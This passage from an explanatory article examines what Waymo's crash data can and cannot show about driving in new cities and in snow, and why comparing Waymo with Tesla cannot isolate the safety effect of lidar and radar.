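Waymo prepares its cars for a city before they carry passengers there. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a process that includes trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads. Quartz (2026) notes a limitation of the safety data, which is that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. Because the city is no longer new to the system by the time passengers ride, the crash record measures how well this preparation works rather than zero-shot generalisation.

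There is little public data on newly opened cities. In the Insurance Institute's study, Austin was the only one of four markets where Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers. Waymo opened its service to the public there only in 2025, so the study covers an early stage. The result fits the idea that driverless cars perform worse at first in a new place, but Waymo had driven far less in Austin than in the other cities, so a few crashes could have changed the result.

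Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, and its 270-million-mile analysis includes five. Waymo gives the mileage for each:

| Area | Driverless miles through June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 34% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 30% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 25% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 3% |

An average dominated by three long-established areas can hide a problem in a newer one. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers in Atlanta but had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes in the other four areas, the overall reduction would still be about 79 per cent, assuming that human drivers crash equally often in all five areas. Measuring how moving to a new city affects safety would require each city's crash rate from its first driverless mile onwards.

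None of the five areas regularly has snow on its roads, except on high ground at the edges. Waymo has tested cars in snowy parts of Michigan and New York State, but its crash comparison provides almost no evidence about winter driving. Snow hides lane markings from cameras, covers sensors, adds false points to lidar data and reduces the tyres' grip. Good performance in the rain in Atlanta would not show how well the system copes with all of these problems together.

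### Separating the sensors from everything else

Waymo and Tesla differ in so many ways that comparing their crash rates could not isolate the effect of lidar or radar, even if both rates were perfectly accurate.

| | Waymo | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Supervision | Nobody at the wheel; staff can assist remotely | A driver who must be ready to take over |
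| Roads | Areas mapped in advance | Wherever Tesla offers the software |
| Bad weather | The company limits its service | Tesla has advertised use even in "whiteout conditions" |
| Fleet | 4,488 cars | About 3.2 million cars that have used FSD |
| Public data | Crashes and miles for five areas | Partly redacted crash reports |

A car with a supervising driver can crash less often than a driverless car with better software. For example, if the supervised car's software made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver corrected 99 per cent of them, the car would crash once every million miles. A driverless car whose software made such a mistake every 500,000 miles would crash twice as often because nobody would correct it, even though its software made mistakes one-fiftieth as often.

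Reporting differs too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn. Tesla's robotaxis would be a closer match for Waymo's cars than Tesla's supervised cars are, but there were only about 1,000 of them in October, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

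In a fair test, one company would train one policy with cameras alone and another with cameras, lidar and radar, using recordings of the same drives. It would then assign the two policies at random to otherwise identical cars with the same maps, routes and supervision. Switching off the lidar in an existing car would not be enough, because a policy trained with a sensor may fail without it, as the six-legged robot did when it received a false map. To measure generalisation, the company would have to run some routes in a city that supplied no training data and test the cars in low sun, fog and dust.

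Crashes are too rare to be a practical measure in such a test. Waymo's cars have about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. If removing lidar and radar raised that rate by 25 per cent, each group of cars would need to drive about 420 million miles, more than Waymo's whole record, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Engineers could learn much faster by replaying recordings of drives in poor visibility and measuring how far away each policy detects the vehicle ahead. However, a replay can't show what would have happened if the car had slowed down earlier.

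Tesla may already have some of the relevant evidence, since its cars have driven with and without radar. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for Tesla's tests in poor visibility from before and after it dropped radar in 2021, any comparisons between versions of the system, and detection distances in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data for the warning system. Tesla's software changed over the same period, so even complete answers would isolate the radar's contribution only if the company had tested both sets of sensors with comparable software.
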